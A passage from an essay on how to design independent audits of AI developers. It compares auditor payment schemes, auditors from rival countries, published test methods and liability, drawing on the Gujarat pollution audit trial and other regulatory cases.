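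But delaying checks until institutions are good would be a mistake. Gujarat's regulator was far from ideal, and all sides considered its audit system unreliable, yet it could use better information when it got it. Independent checks can also show legislators where a regulator needs more power. The second view seems the best supported overall, but the third is right that checks need an authority able and willing to act on them.

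### Designs that leave less to trust

The best evidence supports no longer letting developers choose and pay their auditors, because the Gujarat trial tested this directly, along with rechecks and bonuses. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies probably had more business at stake. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it supports the same conclusion.

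Companies and legislators may resist such a change. When the United States reformed financial auditing in 2002, three former heads of its securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the proposal. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. METR wasn't paid for its investigation at OpenAI, which removed one source of pressure, but it still depended on the company's invitation.

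Using auditors from rival countries could help because they are less likely to share loyalties. Suppose two auditors are each reliable half the time, and each catches 80% of untrustworthy developers when reliable. The benefit of adding the second auditor depends on whether the two tend to be unreliable at the same time. The table applies if their tests miss developers independently, in which case 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of untrustworthy developers get past both auditors when both are reliable.

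| Auditors | Untrustworthy developers caught | Expected loss from an untrustworthy developer | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90 | 0.90 |
| One, reliable half the time | 40% | 54 | 0.84 |
| Two, always unreliable together | 48% | 46.8 | 0.82 |
| Two, unreliable independently | 64% | 32.4 | 0.76 |
| One, always reliable | 80% | 18 | 0.64 |

Two American auditors who hope for work from the same developer may be close to the third row. An American and a Chinese auditor might be closer to the fourth, though the Chinese auditor could also fail a safe American model to help a Chinese competitor. There is little evidence for this design. China, the EU and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which suggests that foreign regulators can act when the manufacturer's home regulator hesitates. But they acted only after the second crash, and aviation regulators have far more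 experience working together than AI evaluators do.

Published methods let other experts find mistakes and repeat a test, so the public can rely less on the auditor's competence. No trial discussed here shows how much publication improves audits. But publication also helps developers prepare for the test. Gujarat dealt with a similar problem by announcing the 20% chance of a recheck but keeping the dates secret. An AI auditor could likewise publish its scoring rules in advance and release the questions only after the test, or release just a sample if releasing the full set would be dangerous.

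Liability would make an auditor pay for a negligent report, or a developer pay for the harm it causes. Gujarat offers only indirect evidence on whether this would work. Auditors there seemed to respond to money, and the plants facing the harshest penalties cleaned up most. But the threat of being struck off hadn't kept auditors honest under the old system, presumably because they didn't expect to be caught. So liability also requires rechecks or some other way of exposing false reports.

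Liability also has a financial limit, since an auditor with $50 million can't fully compensate the victims of a $1 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit and give insurers a reason to inspect the auditor's work. But an auditor afraid of lawsuits might fill its reports with disclaimers that protect it in court and give the public very little information about the model.
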